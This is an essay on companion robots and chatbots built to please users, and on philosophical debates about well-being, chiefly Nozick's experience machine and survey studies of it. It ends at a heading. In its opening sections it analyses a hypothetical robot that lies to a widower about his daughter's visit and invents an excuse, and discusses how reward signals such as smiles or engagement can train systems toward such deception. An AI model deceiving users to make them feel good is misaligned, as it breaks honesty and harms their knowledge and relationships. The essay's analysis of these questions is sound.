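# Pleasure-maximising machines and the difference between feeling well and faring well

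## What is a pleasure-maximising machine, and what is well-being?

A pleasure-maximising machine is a system designed or trained to increase its user's pleasure, comfort or satisfaction, as measured by a signal such as a rating or a smile. Companion robots for older people fit this description at least in part, as do apps that offer a friend or a romantic partner, and general chatbots when people turn to them for comfort. Philosophers have long argued over whether a life that feels good is thereby a good life for the person living it. The question has practical consequences for these machines because someone has to choose their goals.

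Suppose a widower in his eighties lives alone with a talking robot. On Friday evening he asks it whether his daughter will visit on Sunday. She cancelled that afternoon, and her message is stored in the robot's memory. If the robot says yes, he cheers up and spends Saturday looking forward to lunch with her. If it says no, he is sad for the evening, but he might then ring her or invite a neighbour instead. The robot could also remark on how much he enjoys her visits and suggest looking at photographs, which would leave him expecting her without telling him anything false.

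### The systems and the people who use them

The widower is fictional, but ElliQ, a product much like his robot, is on sale. Made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, it is a tabletop device with a swivelling, lamp-like head and a touchscreen. When its owner comes into the room in the morning, it asks how they slept, and it starts other conversations during the day. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old user in the Bronx, who told her robot that her back hurt; the robot later asked about it. ElliQ's makers say they gave it the personality of a "caring granddaughter", according to i24NEWS's *AI companion robot offers new approach to rising global loneliness*.

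More than 900 older New Yorkers have received a free ElliQ through the state's Office for the Aging, and they average 41 interactions a day, according to Origo. Small (2026) notes in *‘She Makes Me Laugh’* that Florida and New Jersey have similar programmes. Only a few thousand units have shipped in the United States since 2023, according to a newspaper report quoted in Instapundit's *21ST CENTURY RETIREMENT*.

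Robotic pets are simpler. Paro, probably the best known, is shaped like a baby seal, and it moves and makes seal-like sounds when someone strokes it. It is an affective robot, meaning one that detects, displays or responds to emotion. Since it does not talk, it could not tell the widower anything about Sunday, and it could mislead him only by seeming fond of him.

Companion apps chat with people on their phones, usually in the character of a friend or lover. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Character.ai, XiaoIce and Replika each have millions of active users, and cites an estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. The paper defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended, so ChatGPT qualifies when someone uses it that way.

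It is hard to say how many people use general chatbots that way, because estimates vary with the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots, and that a third of those consider the bot a friend. Elon's figure is probably higher because its category is broader. According to iDNES.cz's *Přibývá lidí, kteří sdílejí s umělou inteligencí osobní informace*, it includes relationship advice, romantic talk and the search for entertainment. Pew's 4% seems the better guide to companionship in the ordinary sense.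 If ChatGPT's users are representative, most of these people are also younger than the widower, since 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults.

### What such a system might raise

Suppose the robot's makers want to do the widower good. They could try to raise his momentary pleasure, which is how pleasant his experience is from minute to minute. They could try to raise his stated satisfaction, which is what he says when asked whether he likes the robot or how his life is going. Or they could try to improve his well-being, which is how well his life goes for him.

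People's enjoyment, their satisfaction with their lives, and the satisfaction they report can easily differ. A man can enjoy every evening with a machine and still tell his doctor that his life has become empty. He can also report being very satisfied out of politeness or because he has forgotten a bad week.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) understand well-being in terms of what is non-instrumentally good for someone, meaning good for them in itself and not merely as a means to something else. Money is only instrumentally good, because its value lies in what it buys. They add that, on every major theory, a person's well-being depends at least partly on their mental life. The theories disagree about whether it depends on anything else.

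A completely successful deception shows how feeling well and faring well differ. Suppose a widower asks a robot on Friday whether his daughter is visiting that weekend. She has cancelled, but the robot says yes. On Sunday it tells him that a flat tyre has kept her at home. He believes it, never learns that she cancelled, and ends the weekend happier than he would have been if he had known the truth.

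Under hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it, he has had the better weekend. A hedonist need not approve of what the robot did, because a lie can be wrong without leaving its victim worse off. A hedonist will also count the lie's effects over the years, including the pleasant lunch he missed by not inviting the neighbour, and his misery if he one day catches the robot out. But the hedonist denies that the false belief is bad for the man apart from such effects. The theory doesn't favour crude enjoyments either, and a quiet Saturday spent looking forward to a visit counts in full. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) reviews the usual objections that hedonism leaves out meaningful accomplishment, gives weight even to malicious pleasures, and offers no obvious way to compare one person's pleasure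 with another's. It notes that problems with measurement are at best a reason not to use hedonism as a guide to public policy, and have less bearing on whether the theory is true.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are actually fulfilled. The widower wants his daughter to come and she doesn't, so that desire is unfulfilled whatever the robot tells him. He presumably also asked because he wanted to know the truth, and the lie frustrates that desire too. If he would also rather not hear bad news on a Friday night, his desires conflict. Some desire theorists then set aside passing wishes and consider what he wants his life as a whole to be like. Others ask what he would want if he were fully informed and had time to think clearly. He might, on reflection, prefer the comfort, and a large part of the theory's appeal is that the answer depends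 on what he himself would want.

On an objective list theory, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not that person enjoys or wants them. Pleasure is usually on the list as well. The deceived widower therefore gains pleasure but loses knowledge, and the list alone does not determine whether he is better off overall. A list theorist could think that two happy days outweigh one false belief about one Sunday, and still think that a life full of such beliefs would go badly. A difficulty for the theory is explaining who decides what belongs on the list, and what entitles them to overrule a man who would rather have the comfort.

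Experientialism, which cuts across these theories, is the view that a person's well-being cannot change unless their experience changes. A second widower's robot might give him exactly the same answers, but in his case the daughter really did mean to come and got a flat tyre. The two weekends would feel identical, so an experientialist has to conclude that they went equally well for both men. A desire theorist or a list theorist can hold that the second man did better, because what he believed was true. Hedonism is one form of experientialism, but an experientialist could also hold that experiences of beauty or understanding have a worth beyond their pleasantness. The best-known objection to experientialism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a person any experience they like while their body lies in a tank.

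### Signals and proxies

Whichever theory is right, designers cannot measure well-being directly. Gabriel and colleagues point out that no tool directly measures even pleasure. Researchers instead use proxies, measurable signals that stand in for what they want to promote. A proxy has high construct validity when it closely tracks what it stands in for, but the signals that are easiest to collect often track it badly.

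Ratings are the obvious example. If the widower presses thumbs-up on Friday evening, he approves of an answer he can't check, two days before it could disappoint him.

Session length and interaction counts are even easier to collect, because the machine logs them automatically. Hoodline (2026) reports that active ElliQ users in New York have about 37 interactions a day, totalling about 23 minutes, or under 40 seconds each. Those could be cheerful exchanges or requests for the weather. A man who talks to his robot for longer this month than last may be enjoying it more, or may have fewer people to talk to. Knox and colleagues report that XiaoIce's developers explicitly optimised for such engagement metrics, and list such objectives among the likely causes of harm from companions.

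A camera can pick up facial expressions. But people also smile and nod to be polite, as Cowie notes in *Ethical issues in affective computing*, and they often put on a cheerfulness they do not feel. Even a heartfelt smile does not show whether the thing the widower is smiling at is true.

Questionnaires at least ask the person, but the results need careful reading. Press reports on ElliQ repeat a "95% reduction in loneliness" among its New York users. This could mean that loneliness scores fell by 95%, which would be astonishing, or that 95% of users felt somewhat less lonely. The developers' own figure in i24NEWS, that 97% report feeling less lonely, suggests the second reading. The claim is also hard to check, because ICAA's *ROBOPAL ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95 among NYC older adults* (2023) attributes the pilot's gains in well-being to unpublished data. Indicators that seem more objective,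 such as health, have problems too. In a study of people near the end of life cited by Gabriel and colleagues, illness accounted for only 20% of the variation in reported well-being.

The choice of proxy also implicitly favours one theory of well-being. A mood tracker suits a hedonist, but an objective-list theorist would rather count the daughter's visits.

### How a system learns from a signal

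A weak proxy does more damage once a system learns from it. A language model, the program behind chatbots and many AI companions, takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word; software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on conversations they consider good, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, each reply receives a numerical score called the reward, and training adjusts the parameters to favour replies that score higher. The reward can come directly from a signal such as a thumbs-up, or from a reward model, a second model that developers train on people's ratings so that it can score new conversations. Training with such a reward model is called reinforcement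 learning from human feedback.

To fine-tune the widower's robot on examples, somebody has to write a good answer to the question about Sunday, and so has to choose between comfort and truth. If the robot is instead rewarded for his smile, nobody has to make that choice, and training makes whichever answer gets him to smile more the more likely one.

Real products are usually more mixed than this. Dor Skuler, chief executive of Intuition Robotics, described the company's robot ElliQ to Fortune (2023) as "a goal-oriented machine". It prompts people to drink water and take their medicine, which is not always what they would enjoy most. Such a robot is pleasure-maximising only to the extent that its makers select for pleasing the user.

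### Misleading and replacing

A system rewarded for making its users feel good might come to mislead them, and the good feeling it gives might take the place of things that make a life go well. A machine can do either without the other, though people tend to treat the two as one question.

The widower's robot could mislead him without replacing anything in his life. It might falsely tell him that his daughter is coming, while he still sees her most Sundays, phones his brother and plays cards on Wednesdays.

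In another version of the case, the robot is honest. It tells him that she has cancelled, reminds him when he thanks it that it is a machine without feelings, and offers him a quiz, which he enjoys. After a year of such evenings, he has given up the cards and seldom rings his daughter, and she cancels more readily because she knows he has company. He has no false beliefs, but he has undergone hedonic substitution, the replacement of a real good in someone's life by a source of the feeling the good would have given. Knox and colleagues likewise list deception and a decline in the quality of human relationships as separate harms. Cowie discusses deception under its own heading, and elsewhere records the worry that companions let people avoid their friends and family, or let friends and family avoid them.

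A robot can replace human company only if the person would otherwise have had some. Cota's daughter tells her to get out and make friends, but Cota says she would not know how to begin. Dottie Elicati, who had lost her husband of 65 years, told Fortune (2023) she wondered whether she could have got through the months of grief without her ElliQ. For both women, the robot may be filling hours that would otherwise have been empty. Knox and colleagues propose judging harm by comparing the person's life with the companion to their life without it, and to their life with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is more demanding, because Cota could be better off with ElliQ than with nothing and still worse off than with a robot that helped her find company.

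The two questions also require different evidence. Researchers can test for misleading answers by comparing a system's replies with the facts it had stored. To test for substitution, they need to follow people over months and record who still visits whom. Even then, a hedonist may judge the widower's quiz evenings to be as pleasant as the card games and likely to last, and so see no loss to him.

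## Does Nozick's experience machine show that feeling good is not enough?

In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Nozick (1974) imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain to give her the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Her body would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would choose her experiences from a large library, two years' worth at a time, and come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next batch. While in the tank, she would believe that everything was really happening. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in for life.

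Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in, and he gave three reasons. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person. Nozick thought there was no fact about whether someone long in the tank was brave, kind or witty, so he called plugging in "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines its user to a human-made world. It could simulate contact with a deeper reality but not provide it. He thought this explained why people argue so fiercely over mind-altering drugs, which some see as small experience machines and others as a way to reach that deeper reality.

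Nozick then imagined two more machines to supply what the first lacked. A "transformation machine" would first turn the user into whatever sort of person she wanted to be, and a "result machine" would produce in the world whatever results she would have produced herself. He still found something missing, and was most disturbed that these machines would live people's lives for them.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick described the machine again and removed some distractions. The user now enters for the rest of her life and forgets having done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and everyone else may use one too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Nozick asked whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, not whether it was better than a life of torture. He did not object to short visits, and he set aside whether a person could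 know that she was not already inside and whether the simulated world might itself be real.

The same chapter describes an artist who is deceived in ordinary life rather than in a tank. He is proud of his work, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it. His partner is secretly unfaithful, his children secretly detest him, and he never finds out. Few parents would want such a life for their child, however pleasant it felt. According to Nozick, the man feels pleasure because he thinks his children love him, but he wants them to actually love him. The widower whose robot invents a flat tyre is in a similar but milder position.

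### The argument and the question that prompts it

Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, a survey of the debate, reconstructs the argument in two premises and a conclusion. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. A life plugged in to the machine would not be the best life for a person.
2. If hedonism is true, a life plugged in would be the best life for that person.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

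If both premises are true, the conclusion must be too. The second premise follows from Nozick's description of the machine. If only pleasure and pain matter, and the machine can supply any experience, then no other life can be better than life in the machine. Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, allows that an extraordinarily pleasant real life might be as good, but thinks this very unlikely.

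Hawkins also explains that this argument became much more famous than older objections to hedonism because it challenges experientialism more broadly, the view that only experiences make a life go well. Sigmund Freud, in his last illness, refused painkillers because they dulled his thinking. If that was sensible, pleasure is not the only mental state worth having. But a clear head is also a mental state, so a critic of hedonism can accept this example and remain an experientialist. Kraut (2024), in a Tanner lecture, takes this kind of view. The experiences he thinks make a life go well include intellectual exploration, feelings of loving and being loved, and a sense of accomplishment. Nozick's machine could provide those too, so if the first premise is true, it counts against Kraut's view as much as against hedonism.

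Neither premise is about what anyone would choose. But because Nozick presented the case as an offer, many readers take him to argue that the machine is bad for people because they would refuse it. That would be a poor argument, since people often refuse things that would be good for them, and a hedonist denies that wanting something makes it good. Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, concludes that the thought experiment presupposes a desire theory, and so gives no reason to accept or reject any account of well-being. Bramble replies that Nozick explicitly rejected this reading. Nozick wrote in 1989 that connection to actuality is important "whether or not we desire it", and that people desire it because it is important.

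Bramble sees Nozick's offer of a life in the machine as only an intuition pump. Imagining oneself about to enter helps readers notice a judgement they already find plausible, that a lifetime there would not be best. Nozick doesn't argue for this judgement but relies on his readers to share it, and Bramble notes that even some philosophers sympathetic to hedonism do. Readers could equally well ask instead whether it would be best for a sister, or a stranger, to spend her life in the machine.

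Hawkins gives a good example of how a choice can differ from a judgement about well-being. She would refuse the machine because, once inside, she would never learn what became of the people she loves. She is fairly sure she would want to know this even if knowing did her no good. An experientialist can accept this. To use people's refusals as evidence against experientialism, we would have to separate the self-interested refusals from the rest, and Hawkins points out that this already requires a theory of well-being.

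In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Lorenzo Buscicchi prefers a more modest argument from people's choices. If most people care about reality for its own sake, the best explanation may be that reality is worth caring about. This argument depends on what people choose and why, so it is weaker if, as some surveys suggest, their answers change when researchers tell them they are already inside a machine. This problem affects Bramble's version less because its first premise is about what is good for someone.

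Fred Feldman, himself a hedonist, doubts that Nozick intended Bramble's argument. In a 2011 essay, he observed that the 1974 passage never mentions welfare or well-being. Nozick wrote about what "matters to us" and what people want, which suggests to Feldman a claim about what people value rather than about what is valuable. This is a reasonable reading of the 1974 text, which ends with a remark about animals. Nozick says that nobody can claim that only animals' felt experiences limit what we may do to them until someone has worked out what matters to people besides experience and shown that it does not apply to animals. Levesque (2025), in *Expérience de pensée et quête du bien-être*, agrees that Nozick did not explicitly design the case as an attack on hedonism, but adds that he used it as one fifteen years later. Feldman concedes that the 1989 book raises a question about value. He also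 calls the argument that Bramble attributes to Nozick fairly interesting, so the dispute is mostly about who deserves credit for it.

### Reasons to distrust the judgement

A hedonist has good reason to stay out of an experience machine if it might break down, fanatics might storm the building, or the scientists in charge might turn cruel. Bramble replies by asking about a machine that never fails and whose operators remain kind. Most people, he says, still judge that a life inside it would not be best. But it is doubtful that readers can stop worrying just because they are told to. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, argues that someone has to fill in the concrete details that would make these worries irrelevant, and that people may then feel less negative about the machine.

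Other readers may recoil from the tank and the wires, as people recoil from a spider they know to be harmless. Or they may have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are. Bramble thinks Nozick could admit that all this affects what people would choose, since the first premise isn't about choice. But Bramble recognises that this reply is incomplete, because disgust could also distort people's judgement about what is best for someone, which would put the premise itself in doubt.

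People considering the machine may also confuse what is good for a person with what is morally right. Readers who condemn a father for plugging in and abandoning his children may think they are judging how well his life goes, when they are really judging his behaviour. Nozick tried to prevent this by letting everyone else plug in too. Bramble reports that most commentators believe they can keep the two judgements apart, though he does not consider the matter settled. Buscicchi is more doubtful, and notes that the major ethical theories all seem to condemn plugging in. Even a utilitarian who wanted to maximise pleasure would have to stay outside for a while, because she could do more good by persuading two other people to enter.

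The most ambitious hedonist replies try to explain why people would find the first premise plausible even if it were false. Matthew Silverstein, in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), argues that intuitions about well-being tend to reflect desires, and that happiness shapes those desires by strengthening the ones that tend to make people happy and weakening the ones that tend to make them unhappy. Wanting to know how things really are usually helps people manage their lives, so the desire for contact with reality grows. The desire for happiness itself tends to backfire, so it fades. People whose desires formed this way would judge that reality matters in itself, even if only pleasure were good for them.

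Roger Crisp's explanation is evolutionary. Early humans who valued honesty and genuineness were harder to deceive, and so understood their surroundings better. Those who thought achievement mattered in itself probably became better hunters, and the group rewarded them with food and status. Their descendants have inherited these attitudes, and would have them whether or not achievement and honesty are good for people in themselves.

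Bramble raises three challenges to these explanations. First, wanting contact with reality may explain why someone seeks it, but it doesn't yet explain why it seems to her that a stranger would be worse off without it. Second, he asks which intuitions about well-being can be trusted if these can't, since hedonists need some intuitions too. Third, he offers himself as a counterexample, because he finds the first premise highly intuitive yet doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake or values achievement in the way Crisp describes.

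His own case is the least persuasive of the three because it relies on introspection, and an inherited attitude could influence his judgement without his noticing. The question about which intuitions survive is much harder for hedonists to answer. Evolution presumably also explains why pleasure seems good and pain seems bad, so if an evolutionary origin discredits a judgement, it discredits that one as well. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, makes a related point. Even if people's values evolved because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, it would not follow that the judgement that reproduction is good is more reliable than other value judgements. Likewise, even if pleasure has shaped all our desires, that is no evidence that only pleasure is good for us. A hedonist could answer that people know that a toothache is bad by feeling it and need no intuition about it, but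 she would have to defend that claim separately.

Rawlette argues that, in the actual world, people who treat friendship and knowledge as ends in themselves may well end up with more pleasure than people who pursue pleasure directly. Hedonism could then justify treating those things as ends, and a hedonist should expect to find people with intuitions that look anti-hedonist. This weakens the intuitions as evidence against hedonism, but doesn't make them evidence for it, because rival theories predict them too.

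### Could a hedonist accept that the machine is not best?

A hedonist could instead deny the second premise by adopting truth-adjusted hedonism, a theory Feldman has proposed on which a pleasure adds more to a person's well-being if it is taken in something true. One of the two widowers was told truly, and the other falsely, that a flat tyre kept his daughter at home. Suppose, for illustration, that each gets ten units of pleasure from believing that she tried to visit, and that pleasures taken in falsehoods count for a fifth of their usual value. The first man then gains ten units of well-being and the second gains two. Most pleasures in the experience machine are taken in falsehoods, so a life there could easily be worse than a moderately pleasant real one.

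This depends on the size of the discount. If false pleasures count for one fifth as much as true ones, a machine that gave ten times as much pleasure as real life would still give twice as much well-being. To guarantee that no such machine is ever best, Feldman would need to discount false pleasures very heavily or limit how much they can add to well-being.

It is also doubtful whether this theory is still hedonism. Lin thinks it probably isn't, and cites Serena Olsaretti and Michael Zimmerman, who have both argued against classifying Feldman's view that way. In the theory's favour, it does not treat truth as a separate good, since a man who learns a true fact and takes no pleasure in it gains nothing. But the two widowers have exactly the same pleasures and pains, and one is better off than the other. Something besides pleasure and pain must account for the difference, so the theory isn't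 hedonism as this debate first defined it. It isn't experientialism either, since the men's experiences are identical. It more closely resembles L. W. Sumner's theory, which Hawkins describes, that well-being is authentic happiness. Sumner holds that nobody can do well without being happy, but that a happy person is worse off than she thinks if her happiness depends on false information. Both theories are reasonable, but a hedonist who adopts either has conceded Nozick's main point.

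Bramble considers other ways to deny the second premise while keeping ordinary hedonism. One is to say that nobody could survive plugging in, because the machine has to erase the memory of doing so and the person who wakes up inside is someone else. But if kidnappers plugged a man in while he slept, he would have no such memory to erase, and the machine would still not seem best for him. Another is to say that the pleasures of acting freely require real freedom. But the machine could improve the options that appear to the user and leave her to choose among them. A third is to say that simulated people could never have the subtlety of speech and gesture that the pleasures of love and friendship require. Buscicchi objects that this ignores Nozick's stipulation that the machine provides exactly those pleasures. Bramble's more general objection is that the missing pleasures would have to be so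 valuable that no quantity of the others could make up for them.

### Why the machine also troubles desire theories

Many philosophers who reject hedonism because of the machine adopt a desire theory instead. Most people want real friends and real achievements, and someone in the tank has neither, so a desire theorist can say that her life goes badly however satisfied she feels. Nozick did not accept this explanation. He thought that people want contact with reality because it is good for them, and that it would still be good for someone who did not want it.

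Bramble supports him by considering the people who say they would happily plug in. Suppose a man wants only the experiences, and has no desire for real friendship or achievement. He understands exactly what the machine does, and further reflection would not change his mind. A desire theorist has to say that the machine would be excellent for him. According to Bramble, most of us still feel that he is making a mistake, and that the mistake is not about what he really wants. If so, the thought experiment counts against desire theories as well as hedonism.

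The case is weaker against desire theory than against hedonism because it relies on a judgement about people with unusual desires, made mostly by people who do not share them. A desire theorist could borrow Silverstein's explanation and say that we are projecting our own desire for reality onto a man who lacks it. But a desire theorist who dismisses this intuition can hardly treat the very similar one as fatal to hedonism.

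*The desire machine* (Forrester, 2024) describes a device designed to challenge desire theories. It changes a person's desires to match the world as it is, rather than changing her experiences to match her desires. All her desires are then fulfilled without any illusion. A woman who failed to become a surgeon, for example, would now want the job she has. She would also have little motivation to do anything more. Intuitively, the machine has not made her life better, so a desire theorist has to explain why fulfilling these new desires doesn't benefit her as much as fulfilling the old ones would have.

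### Two lives with the same experiences

Much of the confusion about the original case comes from offering people a choice. Lin recommends a different one, which Crisp had used earlier. Two people, A and B, have exactly the same experiences from birth to death, but B has them in an experience machine. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, add that nobody cares about B or depends on him, and set out the argument roughly as follows:

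1. A has more well-being than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A does not have more well-being than B.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

Hawkins tells the story with twins. Molly has a wonderful life and dies at 100. Soon after birth, scientists take her sister Polly away and connect her to a machine that reproduces Molly's experiences moment by moment, so when Molly visits Japan, it seems to Polly that she is there too. Polly also dies content at 100, without ever suspecting anything. Both lives are over, so readers need not worry that the machine will malfunction. Neither twin chose whether to be connected, and readers do not have to imagine giving up their own lives. They only have to judge whether Molly's life went better for her than Polly's did for Polly.

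Lin thinks that comparing lives inside and outside Nozick's experience machine gives us some reason to reject hedonism, but does not decisively refute it.

Bramble is not convinced that the new version is an improvement. He finds it much more intuitive that the twins' lives are equally good than that it would be best for someone halfway through her life to plug in. The lives probably seem equal because of the thought that attracts many people to hedonism, that nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting her experience. Philosophers call this the experience requirement, and in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* Bramble considers it the right motivation for the theory. Since Polly never had a moment's disappointment, a hedonist can ask when her misfortune took place and what it was like for her. The answer has to be that it wasn't like anything, which some people find acceptable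 and others find absurd.

Moral judgments may also influence the comparison. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer point out that in Crisp's version the person in the real world writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries. That life does more good for others, and readers may mistake this for a benefit to the person living it. Philosophers can reduce this problem by giving both people quiet lives that do little for anyone else.

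The freebie problem, as Buscicchi explains it, is that people's preference for the real life would reveal very little. Nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true, and someone who is 99% sure of it should still pick A's life over B's, because contact with reality might be worth something and she gives up no pleasure to get it. In Nozick's original case, by contrast, people who refuse the machine give up a great deal of pleasure, which suggests that they really do value reality. The freebie problem is serious for surveys in which people pick one of the two lives. It is less serious for Lin's argument, because he asks which life contains more well-being, and a hedonist who would pick A's life in case hedonism is false can still answer that they contain the same amount.

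### What follows if the argument succeeds

Suppose that Molly's life did go better than Polly's. Hawkins offers at least two explanations. One is that Polly wanted to visit Japan and never did. The other is that she believed she had been there, so she was wrong about her own life. Either problem can occur without the other. Imagine that a man wants his estranged brother to forgive him, and that his life is otherwise the same in each of four cases.

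| Has the brother forgiven him? | Does the man know the truth? | If only fulfilled desires count | If only knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Worse | Better |
| Yes | Yes | Better | Better |
| No | No | Worse | Worse |
| Yes | No | Better | Worse |

The two theories disagree about the man who rightly believes that his brother is still angry, and about the man whose brother has forgiven him without his ever finding out. They agree about Polly, who has neither the fulfilled desire nor the knowledge, so judging her life worse than Molly's gives no reason to prefer either theory. Fulfilled desire and knowledge might both matter, or something else might. Hawkins also describes a view on which facts about the world have value for a person only if she knows about them. Someone who holds this view could reject experientialism and still claim that nothing affects people's well-being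 unless it enters their experience.

The argument gives even less guidance about how much these other goods weigh. Even if life in the machine is not the best life, it could be the second best. Hawkins's students often object that an orphan living in a slum with no prospect of escape might do well to plug in. She thinks this is reasonable but does not support experientialism, since its critics can agree. Nozick said that happiness was only a small part of the interesting story, but he based this on how little it figured in his own reflections, and nothing in the thought experiment supports it. Lin's comparison does not show how much pleasure the truth is worth either, because it keeps the two people's pleasure equal. Someone could therefore accept every premise and still believe that happiness is nine tenths of a good life and that a lonely friend should plug in.

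## What do people choose when surveys offer them an experience machine?

Nozick expected his readers to refuse the machine but did not survey anyone, and for decades most philosophers assumed that people would refuse. Since about 2010, a handful of researchers have asked students, online volunteers and philosophers whether they would use it. A large majority refuse Nozick's original machine, but that majority shrinks or disappears when researchers change who is choosing, what that person would leave behind, or how much of the real world they would keep.

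### Discovering that you are already inside

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene reversed the offer by asking whether you would leave a machine you were already in. You wake up in a plain white room with a steel contraption on your head. A woman in a white coat explains that it is the year 2659, and that the life you remember is a machine program you chose about forty years ago. Her company interrupts its clients every ten years to check that they are satisfied, and you have chosen to continue three times. You can end the program now, or you can continue, in which case you will forget this conversation and return to your friends, loved ones and projects.

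Greene's scenario is meant to expose status quo bias. Someone who cares above all about reality should refuse Nozick's machine and leave Greene's, while someone who cares only about pleasure should accept life in either machine if it is more pleasant than life outside. A reader who would neither enter Nozick's machine nor leave Greene's seems to prefer whatever life they already have.

But that reader may have a good reason to stay, because his friends and projects are all inside Greene's program and he doesn't know what is outside. Researchers still disagree about how much of the effect is due to bias and how much to attachment.

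### De Brigard's students

Felipe De Brigard tested a reversed scenario in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). A man comes to your door on a Saturday morning and tells you that your whole life so far has been a machine's program. In the wording quoted in a blog essay, *a response to experience machine* (2022), the man apologises because someone else should have been connected. You can go back to your real life, or stay connected and have your memory of the conversation erased.

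De Brigard gave this story to 72 American undergraduates with no background in philosophy. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of the students who were told nothing about their real lives wanted to return to them. Among those told that they were really in a maximum security prison, only 13% did. A third group, told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, split evenly.

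Each version was given to only 24 students, according to *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides (Weijers 2018), so the percentages represent 13, 3 and 12 people. The results for knowing nothing and for having a fortune in Monaco differ by one student. With 24 people, a result of 54% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The prison result is low enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

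The students given the Monaco scenario could have had both wealth and reality by leaving, so anyone who wanted pleasure, reality or both had a reason to leave, but half of them stayed. De Brigard concluded that people are averse to abandoning the life they have been living, whether or not it is virtual. When he told another group that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59% chose to stay, compared with 46% of those who were not told this. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation, adds risk aversion to it, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

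In an endnote to *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers compares De Brigard's 13% with the 84% of his own students who chose reality over Nozick's original machine. This comparison overstates the effect, because the 13% figure comes from students who were choosing between the machine and a prison cell. The 54% is a fairer comparison, and still well below 84%. Even so, the 54% and the 84% come from different groups of students, because De Brigard never gave his own students Nozick's version.

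Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's students stood to lose specific things they valued, such as their relationships and their home. Smith surveyed a more varied group from two countries, and 71% chose to stay in the machine when leaving meant starting a new life. Weijers accepts that such losses may make status quo bias look considerably larger than it is, but he thinks some bias would remain.

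Reversing the scenario doesn't remove the bias either. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversal only makes the machine the status quo, so any bias now favours staying in it.

### Deciding for Boris

Weijers tried to design a scenario in which neither option was the status quo. In August 2012 he handed out seven versions of the thought experiment to first-year philosophy and marketing students, each of whom answered only one. The version he considered least biased is about a stranger called Boris. Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose reality or the machine for good, and he will not remember choosing.

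Of the 77 students who read about Boris, about 55% said he should choose the machine. Only 16% of the 79 who read Nozick's version would have plugged in themselves. *There's No Place Like Home*, a later set of slides by Weijers (2019), divides this difference into three steps. Removing distractions from Nozick's story raised acceptance by 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality added 12 more. On these figures, status quo bias accounts for a fairly small part of people's resistance, unless asking about a stranger also reduced that bias.

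The students' written reasons help explain why the distractions mattered. Buscicchi reports that 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine rejected something the story stipulated, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others said that they had responsibilities to other people. Weijers also attributed 10% of the refusals to an overactive imagination because those students found the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi thinks this is unfair, and he seems right, since the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing.

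The Boris survey also comes closer to the philosophical question. De Brigard asked students what they wanted to do, whereas the argument against hedonism, as Bramble reads it, is about what is best for someone. Weijers asked his students what was best for Boris, and told them to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society. They may not have managed this, but at least he asked about well-being. Weijers concluded that the answers give no strong evidence for or against experientialism.

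Rowland thinks that these results support hedonism even less. Boris's machine is far more enjoyable than his real life, so a student might think that reality is good for him in itself and still recommend the machine because the extra pleasure outweighs it. To remove this difference in pleasure, Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

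Buscicchi dismisses this survey because it did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this complaint and asked all 73 people to explain their answers, and only one said that it made no difference. That is a reasonable reply, but Boris gave up nothing by having reality, so the result is open to the freebie problem. Together, the two surveys suggest that most people would like Boris to have reality if he gives up nothing for it, and that about half would give it up for a much more enjoyable life. This fits Rowland's view that people value both. That view doesn't explain the students who turned down Monaco, where they could have had both, so attachment to the life one already has must also affect people's choices.

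### Do philosophers answer more consistently?

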